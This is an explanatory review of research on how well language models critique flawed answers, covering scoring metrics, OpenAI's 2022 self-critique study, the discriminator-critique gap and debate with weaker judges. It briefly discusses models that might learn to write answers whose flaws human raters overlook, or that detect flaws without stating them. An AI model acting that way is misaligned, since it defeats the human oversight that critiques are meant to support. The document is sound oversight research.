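# How Well Language Models Find Flaws: Measuring Critique Ability Across Model Sizes and Subjects

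## What a critique is and how it can be scored

Large language models are programs that learn from very large amounts of text and write answers, summaries, proofs and computer code. They make mistakes, and since 2022 a growing number of studies have tested whether they can also find mistakes. Researchers ask the model for a critique, which is a written statement of what is wrong with a piece of work. The model that writes the critique is called the critic, and the model that wrote the work is called the generator. Luo, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Critique Ability of Large Language Models*, define critique ability as "the capacity to identify flaws in model responses to queries".

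One of their test questions is how much each razor costs when a buyer gets two packs and uses a $2 coupon. Each pack holds four razors and costs $4, but the second pack is free with the first. The generator calculated that two packs at $4 each, less $2, cost $6, or 75 cents for each of the eight razors. The right answer is 25 cents, because the buyer pays for only one pack.

This example involves three skills. Producing an answer means getting to 25 cents. Discrimination means telling that 75 cents is wrong, without having to say why. The critic's final judgment, "correct" or "incorrect", is its verdict. Critique means pointing out that the answer includes the price of a free pack. A model can have some of these skills without the others. It might work out the price, get 25 cents, and reject the other answer without ever finding the faulty step. It might reject the answer but blame the coupon,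 which the generator handled properly. Or it might fail to solve the problem alone but still notice the free pack when reading the generator's working. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) was the first paper to compare all three skills.

A flaw can be an omission as well as a false statement. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a summary that describes a story's setting as a medieval kingdom but leaves out that the kingdom is in a video game. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) defines a critique more strictly, as a claim with enough evidence for someone else to test it, such as a counterexample or a failing test. The claim can be that the answer contains an error, that the question makes no sense, or that the answer skips too much for anyone to check it in reasonable time.

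Critiques are much harder to score than verdicts, but they are worth measuring separately, mostly because they help people check a model's work. Companies train chat models partly on human judgments of their answers, and McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, argue that this will fail once even seasoned experts cannot reliably tell good answers from bad. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, note that coding models also write more than people can review thoroughly. A reader told only that an answer is incorrect must trust the critic or redo the work. A critique points to a particular place, and checking one place is usually easier than searching a whole program. Saunders and colleagues treat this as a key assumption, but concede that it fails for some questions, such as how to solve climate change,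 where judging a criticism may take as much economics as judging the answer. Critiques can also guide revision. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model to criticise its own mathematical proofs and rewrite them until it could find or fix nothing more.

### Ways to score a critic

The easiest way to score a critique is to check only its final verdict. Researchers collect answers already known to be right or wrong, ask the critic to analyse each one and give a verdict, and count how often the verdict matches the known label. Luo and colleagues and Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) both do this, using different test sets that are both named *CriticBench*. A computer can do all the scoring, but a critic that blamed the coupon in the razor problem would get full marks. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the verdict tests the analysis only implicitly. In *RealCritic*,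 Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) later had people read the critiques and confirmed that a poor critique can still reach the right verdict.

One solution is to grade the critic's reasons as well as its verdicts. For *AdvancedMathBench*, a test of university-level proofs, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had experts read each proof to the end and mark the errors that a small correction would fix, along with the first error that invalidates the argument. A second model then compares the critic's reasons, and the place where it located the error, with the experts' notes. Each critic gets one score for its verdicts alone and a stricter score for verdicts and reasons together. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) uses a simpler scheme with three labels: the critique names the specific flaw, raises some other concern, or raises none. Scoring verdicts alone would not distinguish the first two.

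A tester can know the right critique in advance by planting the flaw. McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that a model had written, and to describe each bug as if they had just caught it in a code review. Graders could then check whether a critique identified that bug. The code may also contain other bugs, however, and a critic gets no credit on this measure for reporting them. Planted bugs also differ from the mistakes models make on their own. McAleese and colleagues describe the planted bugs as more severe on average, and harder for people to spot, than those contractors had caught during their normal work rating answers.

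Flaws that people found in real work avoid that artificiality. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) contains solutions in which experts have marked the errors. For *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) took 20 software projects as they were at the start of 2025 and listed the existing bugs that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. Such a list is a reference set. Matching a critic's findings to it takes some judgment, because two reports of the same bug rarely use the same words. Paina and colleagues count a match when fixing the root cause of either bug would also fix the other.

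A reference set is rarely complete, so a critic that finds a real bug nobody had noticed gets the same mark as one that made up a bug. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own test on known issues, where a person must check any new finding to determine whether it is right. The set also favours flaws that people find easy to see, because someone had to notice each one for it to be included.

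For some work, such as a philosophical argument, nobody can draw up an agreed list of flaws, so researchers ask people, preferably experts, to rate the critique. A single rating loses a lot of information. McAleese and colleagues imagine two critiques of the same program, one that correctly describes a serious bug but adds a false claim, and one that makes two minor quibbles. It isn't obvious which is better, so their contractors gave separate scores from 1 to 7 for whether the critique omitted anything severe, whether it caught a particular known bug, whether it contained invented bugs or nitpicks, and how helpful it was overall. Even with separate scores, raters respond to style, may be unable to check an obscure claim, and may not notice what a critique has missed. Saunders and colleagues raise the more worrying problem that a misleading critique of a good answer can look just like a good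 critique of a bad one.

Tang and colleagues score a critique by whether it leads to a correct answer. The critic reads an answer, criticises it and writes a correction, and it scores if the correction is right. A critic that blamed the coupon would probably arrive at another wrong price and rightly score nothing. A critic can also score by ignoring the first answer and solving the problem from scratch, so Tang and colleagues adjusted their instructions and added a later check to discourage this. The measure also combines finding a flaw with fixing it, so an accurate critique followed by bad arithmetic counts as a failure. As a control, Saunders and colleagues compared revisions that a model wrote after seeing a critique with revisions it wrote without one, which isolates what the critique contributed.

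### Counting hits and false alarms

When there is a list of known flaws, recall is the share of them that the critic reports, and precision is the share of the critic's reports that match a known or confirmed flaw. When the critic instead judges a mix of correct and incorrect answers, the error detection rate is the share of incorrect answers it rejects, and the acceptance rate for correct answers is the share of those it accepts.

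Papers use different names for these measures. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) treats acceptance as the "positive" outcome, so its true positive rate is the acceptance rate for correct answers and its true negative rate is the error detection rate. Lin and colleagues treat "wrong" as the positive outcome, so their recall is the error detection rate and their precision is the share of rejected answers that are wrong.

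Suppose that 50 of 100 answers are flawed and a critic objects to every answer. Its error detection rate is 100% because it rejects all the flawed answers, and its acceptance rate is 0% because it accepts none of the correct ones. Its precision is 50% because half of its objections are justified. If only 10 of the 100 answers were flawed, the same critic would still have an error detection rate of 100% and an acceptance rate of 0%, but its precision would drop to 10%.

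The same drop happens to a skilled critic, such as the one in the table that rejects 80% of flawed answers and accepts 90% of correct ones.

| | Objects to all, 50 flawed | Objects to all, 10 flawed | Skilled critic, 50 flawed | Skilled critic, 10 flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed answers rejected | 50 of 50 | 10 of 10 | 40 of 50 | 8 of 10 |
| Correct answers rejected | 50 of 50 | 90 of 90 | 5 of 50 | 9 of 90 |
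| Error detection rate | 100% | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| Acceptance rate for correct answers | 0% | 0% | 90% | 90% |
| Precision | 50% | 10% | 89% | 47% |
| F1 (precision with recall) | 67% | 18% | 84% | 59% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 50% | 85% | 85% |

In general, if a share *p* of the answers is flawed, the error detection rate is *d* and the acceptance rate for correct answers is *a*, then

precision = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*)).

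The formula for precision includes the share of flawed answers, so comparing precision across test sets with different shares is little help in judging which critic is better. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) argue this at length in *Balanced Accuracy* and recommend the measure in the table's last row, the plain average of the error detection rate and the acceptance rate, because neither rate depends on that share.

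Lin and colleagues use the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, a kind of average that is pulled toward the lower value. On the half-flawed set, a critic that flipped a coin would get an F1 of about 50%, while the critic that objects to everything gets 67%, even though it is no better at telling flawed from sound. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) and Kong and colleagues avoid this by taking the harmonic mean of the error detection rate and the acceptance rate, which gives zero to a critic that objects to everything. Confusingly, both still call the result a kind of F1.

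These remedies need a count of correct answers. A software project has no list of its non-bugs, so a study of real code has to rely on recall and precision, and a critic can raise its recall by reporting more. Papers also define precision differently. *The Critique of Critique* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) splits a critique into its smallest separate points and defines precision as the share that are factually true. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) defines it as the share of the model's points that match human critiques. A true point that no human made raises precision under the first definition and lowers it under the second.

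How much precision is enough depends on what a false alarm costs. Trębacz and colleagues write the value of showing a report to a programmer as

P(correct) × saving − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

As an invented example, if catching a bug saves two hours, checking any report takes 20 minutes, and a false alarm does harm equivalent to losing another 10 minutes, then reports are worth showing when more than about 23% of them are right. When 10 in 100 answers are flawed, the skilled critic in the table is well above that threshold, while the critic that objects to everything is below it.

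### Whose answers, and what "scale" means

In cross-critique a model criticises another model's answers, and in self-critique it criticises its own. Critics are easier to compare fairly in cross-critique, because researchers can collect the answers once and give every critic the same set, whereas in self-critique each model faces different answers. Luo and colleagues reason that self-critique should be hard because a model aware of a flaw would not have made it, and Tang and colleagues point out that critic and generator share the same knowledge and biases. Saunders and colleagues note, however, that recognising an error is often easier than avoiding one.

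The arithmetic above also applies to self-critique. If a model improves until 10 of its answers in 100 are flawed instead of 50, its precision as a critic of its own work can fall from 89% to 47% even if its error detection rate and acceptance rate stay the same. The remaining flaws may also be subtler, which would lower the error detection rate too. A model could therefore become a better critic while its self-critique score stays flat.

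Most of this research addresses whether critique improves with scale, but "scale" has at least four meanings in it. Zhou and colleagues use the number of parameters, the values that a model adjusts in training; their open models range from 2 billion to 72 billion. McAleese and colleagues use training computation, expressed as a fraction of what OpenAI used to pre-train GPT-4. Pre-training is the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Saunders and colleagues had five models that differed in their pre-training data, among other things, so they used loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. They measured it on examples that people had written for the tasks, and a lower loss counts as a larger scale.

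The fourth meaning is the amount of computation a model does at the time of use. Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, and their makers let users set how long it may run. Paina and colleagues vary this reasoning effort, and Trębacz and colleagues vary a similar budget, so the same model can appear at several scales. Running a critic many times also uses more computation, and the results then depend on how the runs are combined. The automatic grader that Kong and colleagues built checks each proof eight times and accepts it only if it passes all eight times. Compared with a single check, this rule gives an error detection rate that is at least as high and an acceptance rate for correct proofs that is no higher.

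## Critiques of summaries: OpenAI's 2022 study

Most of the questions researchers now ask about critiques go back to a June 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI. The team asked whether a model's critiques help the people who check its work, and whether they keep up as models grow and their mistakes become harder to see. It also tried to measure whether a model can point out every flaw it can detect.

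The main task was topic-based summarisation, which meant summarising one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting or a politician's reasons for a decision. OpenAI's contractors wrote more than 6,000 of these questions, with matching summaries, about more than 2,000 passages. The passages were short stories, Wikipedia articles and web pages, which were mostly news. The contractors chose topics that nobody could summarise just by searching for a keyword, and usually included one that the passage did not cover, for which the right answer was empty.

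### Training one model for every task

The team trained each model on several tasks at once. The model learned to write summaries, judge whether a summary has any flaw, and write critiques of summaries. It also learned to judge whether a critique is valid and helpful, and to rewrite a summary with or without a critique. Most of these tasks start from a model's output, so the team collected examples in rounds. Contractors first wrote summaries, then criticised summaries by a model trained on the first round, and finally judged critiques by a model trained on the second. The final training set for summaries contained about 15,000 critiques and 42,000 judgments of whether a critique was helpful.

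Using a single model as both generator and critic makes the later comparisons fairer, since a separate critic might miss a flaw simply because it had learned less than the generator. OpenAI trained the models only to imitate the contractors, without reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well. The critics were therefore unlikely to write anything that no contractor would have written.

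For the yes-or-no tasks, Saunders and colleagues used the probability that the model gave to "yes" as a flaw score for each summary and a helpfulness score for each critique. The critic always writes something, even about a perfect summary, so a user needs these scores to know when to ignore it. The team trained five models this way and ordered them by their loss on the contractors' examples.

Nobody can be certain whether a summary is perfect, so the team also used four artificial tasks in which a program can check both the answer and the critique.

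| Task | What the generator must do | What counts as a critique |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Add two six-digit numbers | A wrong digit in the answer, with its correct value |
| 3-SAT | Set variables to true or false so that every clause of a logical formula holds | A clause that does not hold |
| Alphabetizing | Put a list of words in alphabetical order | A missing or extra word, or two neighbouring words in the wrong order |
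| RACE (reading exams) | Answer several multiple-choice questions about one passage | A question with a wrong answer, with the right answer |

The team picked tasks in which checking a critique is easier than doing the task. Satisfying a 3-SAT formula may take a long search, but it is easy to check whether a single clause fails. In an addition task, one wrong answer to 505,579 + 900,050 is 1,505,629, and the right critique is that the sixth digit from the right should be 4. Model sizes are harder to compare on these tasks than on summaries, because each of the five models trained on its own wrong answers and their training data therefore differed.

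### Helping people find flaws

In the assistance experiment, contractors had to list every flaw they could find in a summary. There were three kinds of summary for each question: one from the best model, one from a contractor doing an honest job, and a misleading one from the same contractor, with a flaw meant to be serious but hard to notice. Two people reviewed each kind. One worked alone, and the other also saw eight critiques from the best model, minus any duplicates, each with its helpfulness score. Each question therefore had six conditions, each covered by a different person. Assisted contractors could adopt a critique by clicking on it, and they edited only 15% of the ones they adopted.

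Assisted contractors found about 50% more flaws. They found at least one flaw in 78% of the model-written summaries, against 54% for those working alone. They also rated the summaries lower on average (4.9 out of 7, against 5.6). The increase was largest for minor flaws, and larger for omissions than for false statements, but the number of serious flaws they found rose too. People took slightly longer with help, mainly because each extra critique added about a minute.

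These numbers don't show that the critiques were right, since someone who reads eight plausible objections may accept a few bad ones. The misleading summaries are a better test, because the person who planted each flaw can check whether someone else found it. Contractors found the planted flaw 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% without them. Each figure has a standard error of 5 points, so the difference is about 2.5 times its own standard error and is unlikely to be due to chance.

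The people who planted the flaws also judged all the other critiques of their summaries. With assistance, the number of critiques they considered valid rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary. The share they considered valid barely changed, at 73% without assistance and 71% with it, so invalid critiques must also have become more common, rising from roughly 0.2 to 0.4 per summary. It is less clear that the model helped people find real flaws beyond the planted one. People found 0.24 of these per summary with help and 0.18 without, and the difference is smaller than its standard error, though the paper counts it as a gain.

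Two design choices made the critiques more likely to help. The team told contractors to read only as much of the passage as they needed, and chose longer passages than those in the training data so that help would make more difference. An earlier version of the experiment, described in an appendix, asked people which of two summaries was better. Critiques written by other people improved their choices, but the improvement from the model's critiques was too small to distinguish from noise, and the team dropped the design. The study is therefore good evidence that a model's critiques help people find flaws, but much weaker evidence that they help people choose the better answer.

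### Self-critique across model sizes

Larger models wrote summaries with fewer flaws. Contractors found nothing to criticise in fewer than 15% of the weakest model's summaries, but in more than 30% of the best model's. The remaining flaws were also harder to describe. When Saunders and colleagues had each model criticise the flawed summaries of every other model, critics did worse on summaries by larger models.

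Contractors still rated larger models' critiques of their own summaries as helpful more often, both across all summaries and across only those in which a contractor had found a flaw. The second comparison matters more because it removes the effect of larger models having fewer flawed summaries to criticise. *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), OpenAI's announcement of the study, states without qualification that scale improves critique-writing more than summary-writing.

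The paper cautions that there is "no strong reason to believe positive critique scaling to be a fundamental trend". The artificial tasks showed similar but less consistent improvement. The training data contained more critiques of larger models' summaries, although the team believed this had little effect. The team also did not know whether the trend would hold if both generator and critic were trained with reinforcement learning. This matters because a generator that learns from human ratings may learn to write answers whose flaws people overlook.

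The standard for "helpful" was also fairly low. The paper prints a random sample of the largest model's critiques, including five of a summary explaining why Mike Pompeo, then the US secretary of state, wanted a narrower view of human rights. All five concern the word "principals", which should have been "principles". Contractors marked the three that gave the right spelling as helpful and rejected the other two, which proposed adding a letter. None of the five addressed whether the summary answered the question. Other critiques in the sample have more substance, such as one that correctly objects that an article about the coronavirus never said a navy ship was moving people away from hotspots. Overall, contractors found the best model's critiques helpful much less often than critiques by people, but more often than those of an instruction-following model with no special training in critique.

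### Using critiques to rewrite summaries

The team also had each model rewrite summaries with and without its own critiques, then had people compare the rewrites with the originals. Only the larger models improved their summaries, with or without critiques. Small models did especially badly when forced to use their own critiques. In the main comparison, a model could keep the original if it gave the rewrite a worse flaw score, so some of the gain comes from discrimination rather than from critique or rewriting.

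Rewriting from a critique seemed to beat rewriting without one only when the model wrote several critiques and used the one with the highest helpfulness score. This takes extra computation, which could instead go toward writing more summaries or rewrites. Writing eight critiques and rewriting from the best one did about as well as writing eight new summaries and keeping the one with the best flaw score. Writing eight rewrites without critiques and keeping the best by the same score may have done better than both. Saunders and colleagues conclude that critiques may not be a competitive way to improve answers when each method uses the same amount of computation. Critiques are still useful because a person can learn from them, unlike the discarded summaries.

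### Detecting a flaw and explaining it

If a model can tell that an answer is bad, can it also say what is wrong? Saunders and colleagues compared the two skills by using each of them for the same job, which is choosing between two answers to the same question. This gives three quantities:

- G, for generator, is the average quality of a single answer.
- D, for discriminator, is the average quality when the model draws two answers and keeps the one with the lower flaw score.
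- C, for critique, is the average quality when the model draws two answers and criticises both, a person checks the critiques, and the answer with the less serious valid flaw wins.

Suppose a generator is right 60% of the time on every question. When it draws two answers, both are right in 36% of cases (0.6 × 0.6), both are wrong in 16%, and exactly one is right in the remaining 48%. The choice between answers matters only in these mixed pairs. Suppose the discriminator picks the right answer in 80% of them, and critiques lead to the right answer in 70%.

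| Pair | Share of pairs | Right after a random pick (G) | Right after the discriminator's pick (D) | Right after a pick by critiques (C) | Right after a perfect pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 36% | 36% | 36% | 36% | 36% |
| One right | 48% | 24% | 38.4% | 33.6% | 48% |
| Both wrong | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | 60% | 74.4% | 69.6% | 84% |

The discriminator-critique gap is D minus C, here 74.4 − 69.6 = 4.8 points. A positive gap means the model is better at detecting bad answers than at stating flaws that people accept. D minus G is how much the model could improve its answers by judging them itself, and C minus G is how much the answers could improve if people checked the model's critiques.

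In general, if the generator is right with probability *p*, and a method picks correctly in a share *s* of mixed pairs, then

accuracy = *p*² + 2*p*(1 − *p*)*s*,

and the gap between two methods is 2*p*(1 − *p*) times the difference in their values of *s*. In the example, that is 0.48 × 0.10. If the generator were right 95% of the time, only 9.5% of pairs would be mixed, and the same difference in skill would produce a gap of just under 1 point. A gap in accuracy can therefore shrink as models improve even if their critiques are no closer to their powers of detection. The formula also assumes that every question is equally hard. A generator that always got the same 60% of questions right would produce no mixed pairs, and all three quantities would be 60%.

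Having the discriminator choose between two answers to the same question avoids two problems with measuring how often its verdict is right. That figure would depend on how many answers are flawed, which varied a lot between the five models. It would also credit the discriminator for recognising hard questions, where any answer is likely to be wrong. Since a summary is rarely just right or wrong, the team measured its quality in several ways, including ratings from 1 to 7 and how often people preferred the chosen summary to a single summary drawn at random. On the second measure, a random pick scores 50% and a perfect pick from two scores at most 75%.

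D and C were above G on every task, except where a model could not do the task at all. So both the model's own judgments and its critiques could improve its answers. The discriminator-critique gap was positive for summaries and 3-SAT, but negative for addition, RACE and, according to an appendix, alphabetizing. For summaries, the gap was about the same at every scale. It may have narrowed with scale on most of the artificial tasks, though RACE showed the opposite trend.

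OpenAI took the result for summaries to mean that models know about some problems that they can't or don't articulate. But the result has more innocent explanations. People can tell cats from dogs in photos without being able to explain how. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a discriminator might recognise the style of a contractor whose summaries tend to have flaws, and guess that a summary is bad without identifying a particular flaw. The gap alone doesn't show whether a model is doing this or has identified a flaw and left it out. Later studies test for such omissions more directly by reading models' reasoning.

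### Why the comparison is uneven

Critiques have an advantage in this comparison because someone checks them before the choice. On the artificial tasks, the checking program never accepts an objection to a right answer. If a critic finds a real flaw in only 40% of wrong answers, the program accepts the critique of the wrong answer in 40% of mixed pairs, and the right answer is chosen. In the other 60%, it accepts neither critique, and a coin flip picks the right answer half the time. The overall success rate is 40% + 30% = 70%, the same as in the example above.

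This critic never has to decide whether an answer is wrong. It can make low-confidence guesses because the checker discards the bad ones. The discriminator gets no such feedback, which could explain the negative gaps. Saunders and colleagues suspect that the gaps would become positive if the model's own helpfulness score replaced the checker, but they did not test this. They also expect the checker's advantage to be small in very large models, because predicting whether a person will accept a critique should eventually be easy.

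The same advantage applies to summaries, so it cannot explain why critiques did worse than the discriminator there. A single poor critique could explain only part of the gap, because when people checked eight critiques of each summary instead of one, their choices improved but still seemed to fall short of the discriminator's.

A bigger problem with the summaries is that contractors decide which one is better, even though the assistance experiment showed that they miss many flaws. Random misses would only add noise, but if contractors keep overlooking the same kinds of flaw, a discriminator trained on their judgments will learn to overlook them too, and its choices will be scored as correct because they match the contractors'. A critique that points out one of these flaws could lead to a better choice that is scored as wrong. Some of the positive gap may come from this bias.

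A smaller test in the paper avoids the problem by using the pairs of honest and misleading summaries, where the better one is known in advance. The largest model picked the honest summary more often with its flaw score than with the helpfulness score of its best critique. Sampling more critiques helped, but accuracy seemed to level off below that of the flaw score. This supports the finding of a positive gap for summaries, although no person checked the critiques in this test, and the helpfulness score may have favoured nitpicks over serious flaws.

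Jan Leike, who co-wrote the paper, describes a broader version of this approach in the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. If someone tampers with an answer, the new version is most likely worse than the original, even when nobody knows how good the original was. This gives researchers a pair of answers with a known order of quality, but Leike warns that it is difficult to make the tampering natural.

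### What became of the gap

McAleese and colleagues extended the work on assistance to computer code two years later, but no published study appears to have repeated the three-way comparison on current models, though one may exist under another name. It is therefore unknown whether the gap for summaries has closed since 2022.

*ValueDCG* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses the measure with the most similar name, but to test how well models understand human values. Its discriminator score is how often a model correctly says whether a short text expresses a value such as security or tradition. For the critique score, the model receives the correct label and must explain it, rewrite the text to express the opposite value, and rebut another interpretation. GPT-4o grades these explanations. The gap is the absolute difference between the two scores, so unlike OpenAI's gap, it doesn't show which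 skill is stronger.

The average gap was 23.4, 24.9 and 26.0 points for Meta's Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models understand values less well as they grow, but the evidence for this is thin. The largest model labelled only 14% of the texts about security correctly, which gave it a gap of 56 points on that value. Without security, the averages over the other twelve values are about 23.5, 24.7 and 23.5, and the trend disappears. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that the two scores cannot be compared within one model, since one is an accuracy and the other a grade. The models were explaining values, not finding flaws, so these results provide little evidence about whether the original gap has changed.

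Other researchers have kept the generator and the discriminator but left out critiques. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, study models that give an answer and then call it invalid when asked to check it. This inconsistency shows that there is still a gap between generation and discrimination, but not whether the model can say what is wrong.

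*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) also tests whether a critic helps someone weaker than itself, but uses a weaker model as the judge in place of the human contractors. A stronger model writes an answer and argues for it, and in some runs it also acts as a critic, which may agree or disagree with the answer. The judge then decides whether the answer is correct. The tasks are 976 programming-contest problems and the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must work out a rule from a few coloured grids and apply it to a new one.

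The table gives the critics' results for each pair of models. The two rates measure only the critic's verdicts. The last column shows the change in the judge's macro-F1 compared with runs in which the judge heard only from the answer's author. Macro-F1 is the average of the judge's F1 scores for correct and for incorrect answers.

| Critic and judge | Task | Critic's error detection rate | Critic's acceptance rate for correct answers | Change in the judge's score |
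|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 78% | 99% | +14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 49% | 97% | +15.7 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73% | 95% | +14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 47% | 96% | +1.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 63% | 84% | −0.2 points |

The first three changes are statistically significant and the last two are not. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of argument rarely changed the judge's decision. But the size of the benefit depends on the set-up. For the larger Qwen pair, a simpler prompt for the judge cut the gain to 7.3 points. Using the 122-billion-parameter model as the judge with the original prompt cut it to 3.3, because the stronger judge needed less help.

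In every pair, the stronger model was better at judging answers than at producing them, but this did not predict where the critic would help. Elasky and colleagues found that the critic helped only when it was better at telling right from wrong than the judge was alone and the judge checked what the critic said, though five pairs are too few to be sure of the pattern. Among the correct decisions they reviewed, the gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 67–82% without a critic but in only 16–31% with one. In one case, the critic correctly warned that a program would fail when the input was 0, and the judge wrongly replied that the program handled 0 as a special case.

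The critics failed in two ways. The more common failure was endorsing a wrong answer, which they did for 22–53% of wrong answers, depending on the pair. In the cases that Elasky and colleagues had another model review, the critic had usually accepted the author's framing of the problem and checked the answer against that instead of against the task. The other failure was inventing an objection to a right answer, which critics did for 1–3% of right answers to the puzzles and 4–16% of those to the programming problems. A false account of what a program does can easily seem plausible if nobody runs the program. One critic traced a correct program line by line but skipped a step that reduces a counter, and concluded that the program would print −1 instead of 3. When the author pointed out the missing step, the critic repeated the same account.

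## Judging answers right or wrong: does the skill follow size and problem-solving ability?

The best critic that Elasky and colleagues tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, still accepted 22% of the wrong answers it reviewed. Would a larger model, or one better at solving the problems, have caught more of them? Most studies of this question score only whether the critic correctly judges an answer right or wrong.

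### Google's 2023 test and the claim that critique emerges

Luo and colleagues, most of them at Google, ran an early test across several subjects. Five sizes of Google's PaLM-2 model answered questions from three sets. GSM8K contains grade-school maths problems, including the one about razors. HumanEval asks for short programs, and TruthfulQA has multiple-choice questions that tempt models into common misconceptions. Each model answered every maths and multiple-choice question 64 times and every programming question 100 times, which produced about 780,000 answers.

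Many of these answers would have been of little use, because the question was trivial or the mistake was obvious. The team first kept one correct and one incorrect answer for each question and model, which left 15,000. For the incorrect answer, they picked the model's most common mistake. For code, they picked a program that passed most but not all of its tests. They also preferred answers with more steps, which tend to be more convincing.

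They then looked for questions that the model answered inconsistently. The correctness rate is the number of times the model gave the right answer divided by the number of times it gave its most common wrong one. For the razor problem the rate was 0.93, so the model gave the right price 93 times for every 100 times it gave its most common wrong price. They kept questions with a rate near 1, which left 3,000 answers, 1,000 from each set.

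On this test, small and medium models, including those from Meta's LLaMA families, did about as well as guessing. PaLM-2-L, the largest PaLM-2 model, was clearly better than chance on maths and TruthfulQA, but it reached only 54.14% on code. Luo and colleagues found the code result unsurprising because even expert programmers find it hard to judge code without running it. They took the overall pattern as support for researcher Eric Jang's suggestion that critique is an emergent ability, meaning one that small models lack and large models have.

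The way the team chose its questions could have produced much of this pattern. Suppose a judge solves each problem itself and accepts an answer only if it matches its own. Let *p* be the chance that the judge gets the right answer, and *q* the chance that it makes the same mistake as the wrong answer in front of it. It then accepts correct answers at a rate of *p* and rejects wrong ones at a rate of 1 − *q*, so

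balanced accuracy = ½ + (*p* − *q*)/2.

A correctness rate of 1 means that *p* equals *q* for the model that wrote the answers, because the wrong answers in the test are that model's most common ones. If that model judged by re-solving, it would score exactly 50%. A stronger model, for which *p* exceeds *q*, would score higher without being any better at spotting flaws. The jump at PaLM-2-L may therefore partly reflect better problem-solving. Luo and colleagues' data show that the selection matters, because when they left it out, PaLM-2 models judged answers more accurately on the questions where their own answers varied less.

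Another reason for caution is that all the models except ChatGPT, which the team included for reference, were trained only to predict text. A model not trained to follow instructions may fail to produce a sensible analysis even if it could recognise the flaw. Scoring only the verdict could also hide gradual progress, because a model might get better at locating flaws before its verdicts improve. Luo and colleagues used the verdict as a stand-in for the quality of the critique because earlier work had found that sound reasoning and right answers usually go together, but Tang and colleagues later found correct verdicts attached to poor critiques.

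Larger PaLM-2 models were better at judging their own answers on GSM8K, but models of every size performed near chance on TruthfulQA. Luo and colleagues suggest that wrong answers in maths are mostly slips, which a model can catch when it checks its work, whereas wrong answers on TruthfulQA come from falsehoods the model has learned, which also lead it to accept those answers when it judges them. They did not test this explanation directly.

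### Answering, judging and correcting in five kinds of reasoning

Lin and colleagues compared how well models answer questions, judge given answers, and correct those answers after the critique. Their benchmark, *CriticBench*, draws on 15 existing datasets in five areas: maths, common sense, symbolic puzzles (such as working out dates), code, and what they call algorithmic tasks, such as counting the objects in a list. Eight models wrote the roughly 3,800 answers, and 51.63% of them were wrong. The table shows some of the results for prompts that included a few worked examples.

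| Model | Answering (accuracy) | Judging (F1) | Correcting (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters) | 45.2 | 25.8 | 45.4 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 31.7 | 41.3 | 42.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 47.4 | 55.7 | 42.6 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 39.4 | 32.5 | 45.8 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 55.5 | 52.5 | 46.9 |
| Mixtral-8×7B | 58.4 | 64.0 | 49.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.7 | 59.9 | 51.2 |
| GPT-4 | 74.3 | 86.0 | 70.0 |
| Guessing, or leaving the answer as it was | – | 50.8 | 48.4 |

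Lin and colleagues describe the relationship between the three skills as linear. Across the 15 models with complete results, the correlation between answering and judging is about 0.80, and it drops to about 0.67 without GPT-4. Phi-2, the clearest exception, answered questions better than LLaMA-2-13B but had the lowest judging score in this comparison. Lin and colleagues suspect that training on textbooks and synthetic exercises taught it to solve problems but not to assess solutions.

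They also report that models beat guessing at critique only above 13 billion parameters. The evidence for that threshold is weak. Mistral-7B beat guessing with about half as many parameters, and so did the chat version of LLaMA-2-7B when the prompt asked only for a verdict. Auto-J and UltraCM, two 13-billion-parameter models trained specifically for critique, scored 65.3 and 61.1, ahead of GPT-3.5's 51.4 with the same kind of prompt. Training for the task seems to have mattered at least as much as size.

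The F1 score makes these comparisons harder to interpret. A judge that rejected every answer would score about 68, higher than every judging score in the table except GPT-4's. A judge that rejects few answers gets a very low score even if its rejections are usually right. Vicuna-13B, a chat model built on LLaMA, rejected 22% of answers when prompted only for a verdict and 4.8% when prompted for an analysis first. Its F1 scores were 41 and 12, both well below what random guessing would score. But these figures imply that nearly 70% of its rejections were right under either prompt, compared with about 52% for random rejections. Vicuna-13B therefore had some ability to tell good answers from bad, and scored badly because it rejected so few.

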